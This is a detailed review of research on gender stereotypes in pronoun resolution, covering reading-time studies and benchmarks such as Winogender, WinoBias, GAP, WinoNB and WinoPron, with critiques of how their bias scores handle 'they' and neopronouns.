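Laboratory studies provide better evidence that stereotypes affect how people read pronouns, because experimenters can choose words with known associations. Kennison and Trofe, in *Comprehending Pronouns* (2003), had people rate 405 nouns for gender stereotypes. They then chose the 32 most suitable for each gender, such as "executive" and "secretary", and used each as the subject of a sentence. The next sentence began with "he" or "she". When the pronoun did not fit the stereotype, people read the words just after it significantly more slowly.

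Such a delay could mean that readers store "male" as part of the meaning of "executive", as they do for "king". Kreiner, Sturt and Garrod (2008), in *Processing definitional and stereotypical gender in reference resolution*, tested this by tracking readers' eye movements. When the noun came first, a later "herself" caused a similar delay after "minister" and after "king". When "herself" came first, readers already knew that the person was a woman, and only "king" caused a measurable delay. The experiment separates an occupational stereotype from lexical gender more cleanly than the MAP edits do, because the two had different effects under the same conditions.

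Brain responses to stereotypical and definitional gender also differ, but only in degree. In 1997 Osterhout, Bersick and McLaughlin recorded electrical activity on the scalp while people read sentences such as "The doctor prepared herself for the operation." Ungrammatical sentences typically produce the P600, a positive wave that begins about half a second after the problem word. Their lab, the Cognitive Neuroscience of Language Lab, reports that pronouns that clashed with a stereotype also produced a P600, but a smaller one than pronouns that clashed with a noun's definition. The wave appeared even when participants later judged the sentence acceptable. Women showed a much larger response than men to both kinds of clash.

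Studies of Russian, whose nouns have grammatical gender, have found similar effects. In *The Interaction of Morphological and Stereotypical Gender Information in Russian* (2015), people took an average of 3,074 milliseconds to read a sentence with "she" after a stereotypically male noun, and 2,592 after a stereotypically female one. *Gender stereotypes in agreement processing with role nouns* (2025) reports that feminine agreement slowed readers down, especially with stereotypically male jobs, but less than ungrammatical agreement did.

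People's beliefs about who does a job might explain all this. von der Malsburg, Poppels and Levy (2020), in *Implicit gender bias in linguistic descriptions for expected events*, tested that explanation during the 2016 US presidential campaign, when many people expected Hillary Clinton to win. They gave each of 24,863 participants one of three tasks: estimating the candidates' chances, completing a text about the next president, or reading such a text one word at a time.

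For much of the campaign, participants on average thought the next president was more likely than not to be a woman. Yet they mostly wrote "they", and wrote "she" far less often than "he". Readers took about 302 milliseconds longer to read "she" and the next four words than "he" and the next four words. A separate experiment with 1,897 people found no reliable difference in how fast people generally read the two pronouns, so that does not explain the delay. Readers were also slower on a second "she" than on a second "he", even when the previous sentence had called the president "she".

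The British results from 2017 were less lopsided. Betting odds gave Theresa May, the prime minister, well over an 80% chance of staying in office, and hardly anyone completed the texts with "he". Even so, people read "he" about as fast as "she" before the election. The pronoun people associate with an office therefore doesn't simply follow their beliefs about who will hold it. This is a problem for using labour statistics to predict responses to pronouns, because even people who correctly estimate the share of women in a job may not show a matching preference for "she".

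Before the election, the American readers were not reliably slower with "they" than with "he". This suggests that "they" was not difficult in itself for the crowdworkers in the MAP experiment. But the election texts mentioned only one person, while the MAP passages always name two, so the crowdworkers could more easily misread "they" as plural.

### Why people still do well on the Winogender sentences

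People can depend on gender in this way and still choose the intended antecedent in about 95% of their answers to the Winogender sentences, because the events in those sentences determine the answer, whatever the pronoun. Wikipedia's writers had no reason to make their pronouns clear without gender, so removing gender sometimes removes information that a reader needs. In MAP, using gender usually leads to the right answer, so a drop in accuracy without it is not in itself a sign of prejudice.

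Lior and Stanovsky (2023), in *Comparing Humans and Models on a Similar Scale*, compared how people answered questions about constructed and natural sentences. The constructed sentences came from Winogender, which supplied about a fifth of them, and the similar WinoBias test. The natural ones came from sources such as Wikipedia and medical abstracts. Each sentence disappeared after a fraction of the participant's normal reading time, and a question followed, such as "What is the gender of the cashier?" The expected answer is "male" if the sentence calls the cashier "him", so answering correctly requires inferring the person's gender from a pronoun. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the stereotype matched the right answer and when it conflicted with it.

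| | Constructed, fits | Constructed, clashes | Natural, fits | Natural, clashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 75% of reading time | 89.8 | 89.7 | 87.8 | 82.8 |
| People, 50% | 88.8 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| People, 25% | 78.7 | 78.5 | 82.6 | 75.7 |
| SpanBERT (2020) | 86.5 | 73.4 | 62.2 | 60.0 |
| s2e (2021) | 91.3 | 77.7 | 61.7 | 59.3 |

Stereotypes barely affected people's accuracy on the constructed sentences but made a difference of 5 to 7 points on the natural ones. The two coreference systems showed the reverse, with gaps of about 13 points on constructed sentences and 2 on natural ones. Lior and Stanovsky suggest that people master the repetitive templates, while the systems do so badly on natural text that stereotypes help them little. The clear content of the constructed sentences probably helps people too. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because natural sentences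 also differ in length and vocabulary and usually mention only one person. The study had only 33 participants, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

In a second experiment, Lior and Stanovsky measured how long people took to pick each next word of a sentence from two options. People were slower to pick a pronoun that clashed with a stereotype. This was true even in the constructed sentences, but only when the slower responses were included. Few Winogender sentences were suitable for this experiment, because in most of them the pronoun comes before the words that settle its antecedent. Someone who has read only "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she" cannot yet know who "she" is. A reader may guess the passenger because of a stereotype, then correct the guess after reading "knew it was too late". In their human check, Rudinger and colleagues recorded only the final answer,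 so they would have counted this reader as correct.

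## What tests limited to he and she leave out

A test of pronouns can be too narrow in three ways. It may use only "he" and "she", or include other pronouns but leave them out of the analysis. It may also place "he" and "she" at opposite ends of one scale, which hides whether an unusual result comes from how a program treats "he" or how it treats "she". The Winogender schemas contain "they", but the bias scores leave it out because they subtract the figure for "he" from the figure for "she". Two other tests from 2018 contain no third pronoun.

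### WinoBias and GAP

In WinoBias, by Zhao and colleagues, each of the 3,160 sentences mentions two people by their occupations and refers to one of them as "he" or "she". A sentence is pro-stereotypical if the pronoun matches the gender of most workers in that person's occupation, and anti-stereotypical if it doesn't. In one example, a salesperson sells books to a librarian because "she" is trying to sell them. This counts as anti-stereotypical because women were a minority of salespeople, but they made up 48%, so the stereotype can't be very strong.

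Some of Zhao and colleagues' sentences require an understanding of the situation. In others grammar is enough, as in "The cook met the cashier and then thanked her", where "her" can't be the cook. Zhao and colleagues scored three coreference systems with F1, which combines the share of a system's links that are correct with the share of the correct links that it finds. In the half of the sentences they used for development, F1 averaged 21.1 points higher for pro-stereotypical sentences than for anti-stereotypical ones, with gaps from 10.6 to 39.2 points across the three systems and two types of sentence. In the other half, the gap averaged 18.3 points.

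The WinoBias researchers' remedy, like their test, is limited to two pronouns. They trained systems on the original texts and on copies with male and female expressions swapped. They also balanced the male and female figures in the Bergsma-Lin counts and used less biased word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words by the contexts they occur in. The neural system's gap on the harder sentences fell from 26.6 points to 1.1, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary text. But swapping "he" and "she" adds no examples of singular "they" or neopronouns, so a system can pass WinoBias without getting better at either.

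Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018) built the GAP data set, presented in *Mind the GAP*, from 4,454 Wikipedia passages. Each passage contains a form of "he" or "she" and two names of the same gender, giving 8,908 pronoun-name pairs. The search first returned nine masculine pronouns for every feminine one, so Webster and colleagues oversampled the feminine ones to make the numbers equal.

Webster and colleagues measure bias by dividing a system's F1 on feminine pronouns by its F1 on masculine ones, so 1 means equal performance. Four coreference systems scored between 0.82 and 0.92. However, picking a name at random scored 0.90, apparently because the passages with feminine pronouns mention more people. When the choice was restricted to the two names marked in each passage, random picking scored 1.06. A ratio near 0.9 may therefore reflect the passages rather than a preference for men.

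### "They" in the Winogender results

A third of the Winogender sentences (240) contain a form of "they". The rule-based program linked the pronoun to the occupation in 1% of these sentences, the statistical program in 50% and the neural program in 36%. Rudinger and colleagues report that the programs often linked "they" to neither person, possibly because the word can be plural.

This explanation is very plausible for the rule-based program, which links a pronoun only to an antecedent that matches it in number and other properties. "The paramedic" and "the passenger" are both singular, so a program that takes "they" to be plural has no suitable antecedent. The statistical program's 50% matches the share of sentences in which the occupation is correct, but this doesn't show that its answers were accurate. A program could also reach 50% by choosing the wrong person every time, and Rudinger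 and colleagues give no accuracy figures for "they".

If the bias score were calculated with "they" in place of "she", the average would be 1 − 72 = −71 for the rule-based program, 50 − 71 = −21 for the statistical one and 36 − 87 = −51 for the neural one. A program with no gender stereotypes could produce scores that look this biased by treating "they" as plural, so it was reasonable to leave "they" out of the scores.

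Comparing occupations might still have been useful. "They" is equally ambiguous in a sentence about a nurse and one about a surgeon, so ambiguity alone would not explain it if a program linked "they" to nurses more often. But with four "they" sentences per occupation, only a large and consistent pattern would have been convincing.

### What a third pronoun adds to a comparison of two

Leaving out the third pronoun also makes the results for "he" and "she" harder to interpret. These two invented programs have the same Winogender score for an occupation:

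| | "She" linked to the occupation | "He" linked to the occupation | Third pronoun linked to the occupation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 25% | 75% | 75% | −50 |
| Program B | 25% | 75% | 25% | −50 |

Suppose program A links "he" and "they" to the occupation equally often but "she" less often, while program B links "she" and "they" to it equally often but "he" more often. Someone correcting the programs would look for different causes, but a score that compares only "he" and "she" can be the same for both. Comparing each pronoun's rate with the correct rate of 50% is not much help in distinguishing them, because some programs, including the neural one, choose the occupation too often whatever the pronoun.

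The subtraction also counts every increase for "he" as a decrease for "she". A program could be unusually likely to link both pronouns to nurses, or unusually unlikely, and still score zero. Gautam and colleagues later scored the pronouns separately and found that biases about them are not simply opposites. But a third pronoun works as a point of comparison only if the program recognises it as a word for one person, which is doubtful for "they" in the Winogender results.

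### Tests of singular "they" and neopronouns

Baumler and Rudinger (2022), in *Recognition of They/Them as Singular Personal Pronouns in Coreference Resolution*, tested whether coreference systems recognize singular "they". They rewrote sentences from Winogender, WinoBias and two other collections so that "they" could refer to either a group or a named person. In one pair, paramedics try to help Riley "even though they knew it was too late" or "even though they were already dead". "They" means the paramedics in the first sentence and Riley in the second. The resulting dataset, WinoNB, has 4,077 templates and 15 names to put in them. Another version uses "someone" instead of a name.

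The table shows how often five coreference systems found the right antecedent.

| System | A named person | "Someone" | A group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Manning's neural program | 1.0% | 1.1% | 95.6% |
| Hugging Face's extension of it | 1.3% | 2.0% | 98.8% |
| End-to-End | 0.8% | 41.6% | 98.4% |
| SpanBERT | 6.7% | 49.0% | 92.4% |
| BERT | 14.5% | 61.8% | 84.6% |

The first row describes the same neural program that Rudinger and colleagues tested. It linked "they" to a single person in at least 36% of the Winogender sentences, where it had no group to choose, but hardly ever did so in WinoNB. The program can therefore link "they" to one person but strongly favors a group. This is good evidence that the plural reading affected the Winogender results.

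Baumler and Rudinger suspect that the systems were trained on too few examples of singular "they". They checked 100 sentences containing "they" or "them" from OntoNotes, a collection of texts widely used to train coreference systems, and found none in which the pronoun referred to a particular person who goes by "they". A sample of this size can't rule out a share of up to about 3%, but such uses are clearly uncommon in OntoNotes. BERT, which did best on named people, was also trained on Wikipedia, which has allowed singular "they" since at least 2017. SpanBERT was trained on Wikipedia too but did only half as well, so exposure to singular "they" can't be the whole explanation.

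WinoNB uses occupations only to make the situations clear, so it does not test occupational stereotypes. It also can't include neopronouns, because it depends on a pronoun that can be either singular or plural.

Cao and Daumé III included neopronouns by collecting texts that already use them. Their data set, GICoref, has 95 documents drawn from Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, LGBTQ periodicals, and fan fiction. In some of them, a person's name or pronouns change partway through, or one character misgenders another. The best of five systems reached an F1 of about 34%, whereas one of the five had scored 60% on a standard test. The GICoref texts differ from that test in many other ways, so pronouns can't account for the whole difference.

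The rate at which the systems recognised pronouns at all is more informative. In these texts, they found about 13% of neopronouns on average, but three systems found between 20% and 25% and two found none. A system that detects a pronoun may still link it to the wrong person. In a sentence where Tom looks at "herself" in the mirror, two systems linked "herself" to Mary from the sentence before, although English grammar requires it to refer to Tom.

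The Swedish pronoun *hen* is gender-neutral and always singular, so it avoids a problem with the English "they", which could in principle refer to both people in a sentence. The Swedish Academy added *hen* to its glossary in 2015. *The Swedish Winogender Dataset* (Hansson, Mavromatakis and colleagues, 2021) uses it alongside *han* ("he") and *hon* ("she") in 624 sentences modelled on the English ones. In one, a physician tells a patient that *hen* needs more rest, and *hen* must refer to either the physician or the patient.

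*Hen* has a different weakness because it became common only recently. A system that learned from older texts may fail to resolve it because the word is rare in them. Hansson and colleagues describe the sentences and accompanying statistics but test no systems, so their study can't show how large this effect is. *SweWinogender 2.0* (Researchdata.se, 2023) changed the task from finding the antecedent to natural language inference, in which a system decides whether one sentence follows from another.

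### Language models in 2025 and 2026

The English results above describe systems from about 2010 to 2020, and recent language models handle singular "they" and neopronouns far better.

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people and more than 40 combinations of language models and prompts to classify 174 uses of "they" from Reddit as plural, generic (as in "any expert worth their salt") or referring to one specific person. The best model, Kimi K3 with web search, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the majority vote of 48 people with a background in English or linguistics. One student scored 95.7% on a subset of the comments, higher than any model.

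Kimi K3 made no mistakes on plural "they" but was significantly less accurate when the word referred to a specific person, so the preference for the plural has shrunk but not quite disappeared. Because plural uses are by far the most common in ordinary text, Hartmann estimates that the model's accuracy there would be 98.6%. Such a high overall figure can hide errors in the rarer uses. Hartmann also excluded truly ambiguous comments, which probably made the task easier.

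The evidence on neopronouns comes from *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025). In its main test, a model reads which pronouns a person uses and must fill a gap in a sentence with the right form. The table shows accuracy first without examples of the task, then with them.

| Model | "He" | "They" | "Xe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% / 93.3% | 98.2% / 99.4% | 96.1% / 98.8% |
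| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% / 86.4% | 99.1% / 96.3% | 100% / 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% / 80.3% | 94.2% / 98.4% | 71.5% / 97.7% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% / 76.3% | 64.4% / 79.4% | 55.7% / 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% / 77.9% | 24.0% / 99.7% | 46.5% / 92.6% |

Without examples, older models averaged 31.0% accuracy for "they" and 7.6% for neopronouns in the original version of this test. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, were over 92% accurate for every pronoun other than "he" and "she". When given examples, all five models were more accurate with "they" than with "he".

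DeepSeek-V3's low scores without examples are more likely due to a misunderstanding of the task or the answer format than to rare pronouns, since examples largely fixed the problem. Tang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek and Qwen models may have learned from less English text, but that would hardly explain a score of 21% on "he".

These studies test whether a model can tell if "they" is singular or plural, or can reuse a pronoun it has just read, but not whether it links "they" or "xe" more readily to a nurse than to a surgeon. Specialised coreference systems also remain in use, and Hartmann notes that they clearly beat language models at a 2025 competition. Some current systems may therefore still have trouble with "they", though the results for it are old.

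### The argument against the binary form

In *Some Myths About Bias*, Calado (2025) argues that the problem is more fundamental than missing pronouns. The argument comes from queer studies, which examines how societies define and regulate gender and sexuality. Scholars such as Judith Butler and Eve Kosofsky Sedgwick hold that a pair of opposed terms makes its members look equal and opposite, which hides differences in power and makes whatever fits neither term hard to describe. For example, "heterosexual" and "homosexual" look symmetrical, but according to historians whom Calado cites, the idea of a heterosexual identity emerged only as doctors were defining homosexuality, and it served as the contrasting norm.

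Calado finds two "myths" in research on gender bias. The first is that bias is categorical, so a single score can show whether it is present. Such a score can't distinguish between a stereotype, an insult and a lack of mentions. The second is that bias is zero-sum, so making the values for women and men equal removes it. But exchanging "bachelor" for "spinster" changes more than the gender of a sentence, because only "spinster" is an insult.

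Most of Calado's evidence concerns word vectors. A method from 2016 adjusts them so that, for example, "babysit" is equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather". Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found in 2019 that "nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver" after this adjustment, so the stereotype remained in distances the method had not equalised.

Calado leaves coreference to future work, and the argument applies only partly to it. It fits the Winogender score well, since the score treats "he" and "she" as symmetrical and takes zero as the ideal, and it also fits the gender-swapped texts of Zhao and colleagues. The charge that researchers treat bias as simply present or absent is less fair, because a gap of 21.1 points is a matter of degree, and both Zhao and colleagues and Rudinger and colleagues warn that their tests cannot prove a system unbiased.

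The word-vector example also doesn't show that binary thinking caused the failure. The method may have failed because it changed too few of the relations between words, an explanation that requires no theory of gender. The argument is more useful as a warning about what a single score can miss than as an account of why particular methods fail.

Nor is it an argument for adding pronouns. Calado doesn't discuss non-binary identities in any detail or recommend giving up binary categories, and a test with many pronouns can still reduce everything to one symmetrical ideal. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, tested 22 language models with eleven pronoun sets and averaged seven measures into one index. For the measure about occupations, a model repeatedly continues a text such as "My friend is a doctor", and the score for each prompt is

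1 − Σ (*O*<sub>g</sub> − 1/*G*)².

Here *O*<sub>g</sub> is the share of the pronouns that belong to set *g*, and *G* is the number of sets. The score is highest when a model uses every set equally often.

Shan and colleagues leave "they" out of this measure because most models produce it so often that it would skew the results. If the other ten sets make up the total, the ideal share of each is 10%. A model that uses "he" and "she" equally often and nothing else scores 1 − (2 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.1²) = 0.60. A model that always writes "he" scores 1 − (0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) = 0.10. But a model that writes "they" 95 times and "he" 5 times also scores 0.10, because only the five uses of "he" count. The score doesn't reflect the most important fact about this model's behaviour here, which is that it almost always avoided guessing the doctor's gender.

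### Reasons for testing only "he" and "she"

Researchers have a practical reason to use only two pronouns, because rare forms yield little data. Even "she" was so much rarer than "he" in the search for GAP passages that Webster and colleagues had to oversample it, and Cao and Daumé III had to look in particular kinds of publications to find enough neopronouns. Rarity is a good reason for a test made of existing texts to be small or narrow, but a weak one for limiting templates, because putting "xe" into the Winogender slots would produce another 240 sentences without any search.

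The scarcity of pronouns such as "xe" matters more for interpreting the results. A system that fails on "xe" may never have learned the word, and then its failure isn't evidence of a stereotype. The person referred to is worse off whatever the cause. Cao and Daumé III give the example of a search engine that ranks pages partly by how often they mention someone. If its coreference system doesn't recognise "xyr", it may miss some mentions of a person who uses that pronoun and rank pages about them too low.

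"They" can be singular or plural, and this ambiguity is a real obstacle in sentences like Winogender's, though WinoNB shows that a test can measure the plural reading. The ambiguity is a reason to be careful with "they", but not to leave out every other pronoun, since *hen* and "xe" don't have it.

The best reason to limit a test to "he" and "she" is that differences between women and men are important enough to study on their own. Webster and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of the gendered pronouns in the test portion of OntoNotes were feminine, and that researchers had not traditionally compared systems' performance by gender. A system could do badly with "she" and still get a good overall score, and a test that compares only "he" and "she" can reveal this.

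This reply justifies using a narrow test, but not drawing a broad conclusion from it. Zhao and colleagues call a system "gender biased" if it does better on pro-stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones. A system with no such gap may still be unable to recognise "xe" as a pronoun, since the test covers only "he" and "she".

### "They" as a column for non-binary people

Adding "they" to the results to stand for non-binary people would not solve the problem, because it is a worse proxy for them than "he" is for men or "she" is for women. Many non-binary people do not go by "they" alone, and the word has many other uses. Even Hartmann's category for specific individuals includes people whose gender the writer doesn't know or doesn't mention, as in "our lawyer and their trainees".

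"She" can set off a stereotype about women because the word is generally connected with them, but "they" has no such general connection with non-binary people. If a program rarely links "they" to "the surgeon", the reason may be that it treats "they" as plural, not that it has learned a stereotype about who becomes a surgeon. "Xe" is more closely connected with non-binary people, but a program can't have learned many associations with a word that hardly ever appears in its training data.

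Employment statistics also lack a third gender category. Hansson and colleagues give the shares of women and men in each Swedish occupation and call the question of how to move beyond two genders in such statistics "as yet unsolved". In its documentation, Språkbanken Text (2021), a language-data centre at the University of Gothenburg, suggests comparing a system's answers for *hen* with these statistics. The comparison could show whether the system treats *hen* more like *han* or *hon*, but not whether its answers reflect the share of non-binary people in an occupation.

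Some recent tests that include more pronouns make explicit the assumption that a pronoun indicates a person's gender. Shan and colleagues call their eleven pronoun sets "gender identities". Tang and colleagues ask models to infer a person's gender from a sentence such as "Xe cried loudly and often", and accept only "non-binary" as correct. For "he", the required answer is "male", even if the person has a typically female name. When the name was typically female, Claude 4 Sonnet gave the required answer 41.7% of the time and GPT-4o 98.2%. The lower score may reflect a stereotype about names, but a model would also lose points if its answers allowed for women or non-binary people who go by "he".

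Reporting the results by pronoun, without gender labels, avoids this problem for "xe" as it does for "she".

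## WinoPron and the measurement of pronoun bias without social gender

WinoPron is a set of 1,440 test sentences for measuring how a system treats each pronoun without deciding which gender the pronoun stands for. Gautam and colleagues built it from the occupations in the Winogender schemas after finding faults in the original templates. They also replaced the Winogender score with a method that counts biases separately for each pronoun form, such as "she", "her", "they" and "xem", and does not use labour statistics.

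### Faults in the Winogender templates

Gautam and colleagues count 120 Winogender templates, leaving out the versions with "someone". There are 89 with a slot for a nominative pronoun ("he"), 27 for a possessive one ("his") and only 4 for an accusative one ("him"). Rudinger and colleagues analysed all of them together. That would be harmless if systems treated every form of a pronoun alike, but four accusative templates are too few to check whether they do. Different occupations can also be scored on different forms. For example, the nurse's score comes from "his" and "her", and the paramedic's from "he" and "she".

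Some pairs of templates are not parallel. The two sentences in a pair should be identical until the pronoun, so that only the ending reveals the antecedent. In one counselor sentence, the counselor tells the patient that "he" had a duty to report certain issues, while in the other the patient tells the counselor that "he" had a history of substance abuse. The pronoun refers to the person named first in both, so, as Gautam points out, a system could get such a pair right by always choosing the person named first.

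About 20 of the 120 Winogender templates (17%) need a different verb when the pronoun is "they" ("he was" but "they were"), so their sentences differ in more than the pronoun. Gautam and colleagues also found typographical errors.

The faults have little effect on the comparison of "he" with "she", because both sentences in a minimal pair come from the same template. The faults matter more for accuracy, which a crude rule can inflate, and for comparisons between occupations or with "they".

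### The new sentences

WinoPron keeps the 60 occupations and almost all of the participants, though it pairs the examiner with an intern instead of a victim. Each occupation has three pairs of templates, one pair for each grammatical case, which makes 60 × 3 × 2 = 360 templates. Filling each template with four pronoun sets (he/him/his, she/her/her, they/them/their and xe/xem/xyr) gives 1,440 sentences.

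In the pair of possessive-pronoun templates about a counselor, the counselor tells the patient either that "his qualifications were in psychology" or that "his insurance" covered the sessions. The sentences are in the past tense and avoid "was" and "were", so any pronoun fits without other changes. A program checked that the two templates in every pair are identical up to the pronoun slot.

Writing unambiguous sentences was difficult. If an advisor and a student discuss "their future", the future may belong to both of them. If a doctor and a patient discuss "her diagnosis", the doctor may have made it or the patient may have received it. Gautam and colleagues discarded such templates. Two of the researchers wrote and checked the final versions, and a third person judged that all were grammatical and that 98.2% had a single, correct antecedent. This check was less thorough than Winogender's,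 in which ten people judged each sentence.

Each sentence also has a simpler version that mentions only one person. A system that fails on these simpler versions probably can't do the task at all, or has misunderstood the instructions.

### Why systems do worse on WinoPron

Gautam and colleagues tested nine systems, none of which is current. LingMess and CAW-coref are specialised coreference systems from 2023. SpanBERT is a language model from 2020, which was trained further on coreference and tested in a "base" and a "large" version. FLAN-T5 is a general language model, tested in five sizes. The researchers asked it in words whom the pronoun referred to. The table gives F1 in percent, first for each whole dataset and then for each grammatical case in WinoPron.

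| System | Winogender | WinoPron | Nominative | Accusative | Possessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingMess | 85.5 | 64.4 | 73.5 | 52.2 | 67.4 |
| CAW-coref | 81.3 | 67.3 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 66.5 |
| SpanBERT-base | 71.8 | 61.6 | 67.2 | 54.6 | 62.9 |
| SpanBERT-large | 82.0 | 70.1 | 77.2 | 59.5 | 73.6 |
| FLAN-T5-small | 52.2 | 51.6 | 51.9 | 50.4 | 52.3 |
| FLAN-T5-base | 66.6 | 62.4 | 65.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
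| FLAN-T5-large | 89.2 | 78.0 | 85.1 | 69.9 | 79.1 |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 97.4 | 89.0 | 94.7 | 82.5 | 89.7 |
| FLAN-T5-xxl | 97.5 | 88.8 | 96.7 | 79.1 | 90.7 |

Every system did worse on WinoPron than on Winogender, by 10 points on average. Part of the drop comes from the larger share of accusative pronouns, which rose from 3% of the templates to 33%. Weighting the results for the three cases by their shares in Winogender shrinks the average drop to about 5 points. The rest could come from new wording, the removal of shortcuts or the addition of "xe". LingMess, for instance, scored only 8.5 on sentences with "xe".

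Accusative pronouns were the hardest for all nine systems. Gautam and colleagues suggest that frequency is part of the reason, since "him" occurs about half as often as "he" or "his" in large collections of training text. But frequency can hardly be the main reason for the largest FLAN-T5 model. It scored 87.3 on "xe" and its other forms, close to its 90.2 on "he", "him" and "his", even though the "xe" forms are far rarer than "him". Its score on accusative pronouns was more than 17 points below its score on nominative ones.

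Results on the sentences with only one person suggest a grammatical explanation instead. SpanBERT-large scored 99.3 on these when the pronoun was nominative and 67.5 when it was accusative, even though there was no second person to confuse with the first. An English accusative pronoun often has to refer to someone other than the subject. In "The counselor thanked him", for example, "him" can't be the counselor. A system that has learned this pattern may be less likely to link "him" to the counselor even where grammar allows it. Gautam and colleagues also mention possible quirks of their dataset. They found accusative templates particularly hard to write, and the published check doesn't show whether people also find them harder to interpret.

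A system can score well on single sentences while failing to tell the two people apart. SpanBERT-large answered 69.7% of the sentences correctly, but got both sentences right in only 41.2% of the pairs that used the same pronoun. It therefore got exactly one right in about 57% of the pairs, as happens when a system chooses the same person both times. SpanBERT-base got exactly one right in about 74%.

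Gautam and colleagues write that even the best model on this measure, FLAN-T5-xl, solves only 51.4% of the pairs. The scoring must have been stricter than one answer per sentence, because the model answered 88.5% of sentences correctly and so would have solved at least 77% of the pairs, even if every mistake fell in a different pair. The researchers put each question to FLAN-T5 in several wordings, and probably counted a pair as solved only if the model was right in all of them.

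### How the method counts a bias

If a system links "she" to the wrong person, it may have a bias about "she" or may simply be unable to resolve the sentence. The new method tries to separate these explanations by comparing pronouns within a pair of templates. It has three steps:

1. Keep the pairs that the system attempts, meaning that it links the pronoun to one of the two people in both sentences, rightly or wrongly.
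2. Of these, keep the pairs that it solves with at least one pronoun, getting both sentences right.
3. In the remaining pairs, find the pronouns with which it fails. If it links the pronoun to the occupation in both sentences, count a positive bias between the two. If it links the pronoun to the other person in both, count a negative bias.

The counselor's possessive pair, with invented answers, shows how this works:

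| Pronoun | Whose qualifications? (counselor) | Whose insurance? (patient) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| her | Counselor | Patient | Solved |
| his | Counselor | Counselor | Positive bias |
| their | Patient | Patient | Negative bias |
| xyr | Patient | Nobody | Not attempted |

The system solved the pair with "her", so it can apparently work out who has qualifications and who has insurance. Under this method, the system's failures with "his" and "their" therefore count as effects of the pronouns. A system might also swap the two people, giving the patient the qualifications and the counselor the insurance, which favours neither person. Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) draw no conclusion about bias in such cases in *Revisiting English Winogender Schemas for Consistency, Coverage, and Grammatical Case*, an earlier version of the WinoPron paper.

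For each form, the researchers then calculate

bias rate = biased pairs / pairs attempted with this form and solved with at least one.

The method distinguishes systems that can have the same Winogender score. It records a positive bias for "he" if a program goes wrong by linking every "he" to the paramedic, and a negative bias for "she" if the program goes wrong by never linking "she" to the paramedic. A program that links every pronoun to the paramedic never solves the pair, so the method doesn't count that pair.

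However, the second step can also remove the most extreme stereotyping. Suppose a system links "he" to the surgeon in both sentences of a pair, and links "she", "they" and "xe" to the child in both. The pronoun alone determines its answers, and its Winogender score for "surgeon" would be −100. But the system doesn't solve the pair with any pronoun, so the new method counts no bias. The rule-based program of 2018 behaved almost like this for nouns it had recorded as male.

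The second step is also a weak test of ability, because a system can pass it by luck. A system that picks one of the two people at random in every sentence solves a pair with a given pronoun a quarter of the time, so it solves a pair with at least one of four pronouns in 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68% of cases. By the formula above, its bias rate would be about 42%, although it has neither the ability to resolve pronouns nor a bias. SpanBERT-large resolved 60% of the templates correctly with all four pronouns, compared with 6% for random guessing, but some of its apparent biases may still be guesses that happened to differ between pronouns. Adding pronouns makes the problem worse, because each gives the system another chance to solve the pair by luck. Requiring success with two or three pronouns would help.

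### What SpanBERT's biases look like

Gautam and colleagues applied the method to the two versions of SpanBERT. The smaller version had higher bias rates, and both had more negative than positive biases. They print a sample of the biases of SpanBERT-large, which includes these:

| Form | Positive bias | Negative bias |
|---|---|---|
| he | engineer, painter | receptionist, secretary |
| him | none | dietitian, secretary |
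| his | practitioner, chef | hairdresser, secretary |
| she | hairdresser, painter | accountant, plumber |
| her (accusative) | cashier | firefighter, mechanic |
| her (possessive) | practitioner, painter | accountant, surgeon |

Many of these biases match familiar stereotypes. The system tends not to link "he" to receptionists, "she" to plumbers, or "he", "him" and "his" to secretaries. This is only a sample, so it can't show what share of the biases the method found are stereotypical.

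In the sample, "she" and "they" both have a negative bias with "accountant" and "plumber", and possessive "her" and "their" both have one with "accountant" and "surgeon". The system may therefore associate these jobs with "he" rather than being biased against "she" in particular. That would still fit the stereotype that accountants are men, but the errors would affect anyone who isn't referred to as "he".

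Gautam and colleagues use the word "baker" as an example to argue that biases are not opposites. SpanBERT-large has a positive bias between "baker" and "her", "their" and "xyr", but no negative bias between "baker" and "his". The example is weaker than it looks, because the method could not have given any other result for "his". A pair counts only if the system solves it with at least one pronoun. SpanBERT-large failed with "her", "their" and "xyr", so it must have succeeded with "his", and a success can't count as a bias. In a test with only "he" and "she", the method could never find opposite biases for the same pair.

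The baker also shows why "positive bias" is a risky label. The system treats "their" and "xyr" in the same way as "her", so it probably tends to choose the baker in these sentences whatever the pronoun, with "his" as the exception. It may even have got the "his" sentences right because a slight tendency not to link "his" to bakers cancelled out the general tendency to choose the baker. Someone who saw only the results for "her" and "his" might instead conclude that the system associates baking with women.

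"Painter" is better evidence that biases for "he" and "she" need not be opposites. SpanBERT-large has a positive bias between "painter" and both pronouns, and the two biases would cancel out in the Winogender score.

### The overlap between forms and between models

If SpanBERT consistently associated women with certain occupations, one might expect bias to appear in the same occupations for "she" and "her". Gautam and colleagues compare sets of biased occupations using the Jaccard index, the number of occupations in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The index is 0 if the sets have no occupations in common and 1 if they are identical.

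| Comparison | he | she | they | xe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: nominative and accusative | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Base: accusative and possessive | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Base: nominative and possessive | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Large: nominative and accusative | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Large: accusative and possessive | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Large: nominative and possessive | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
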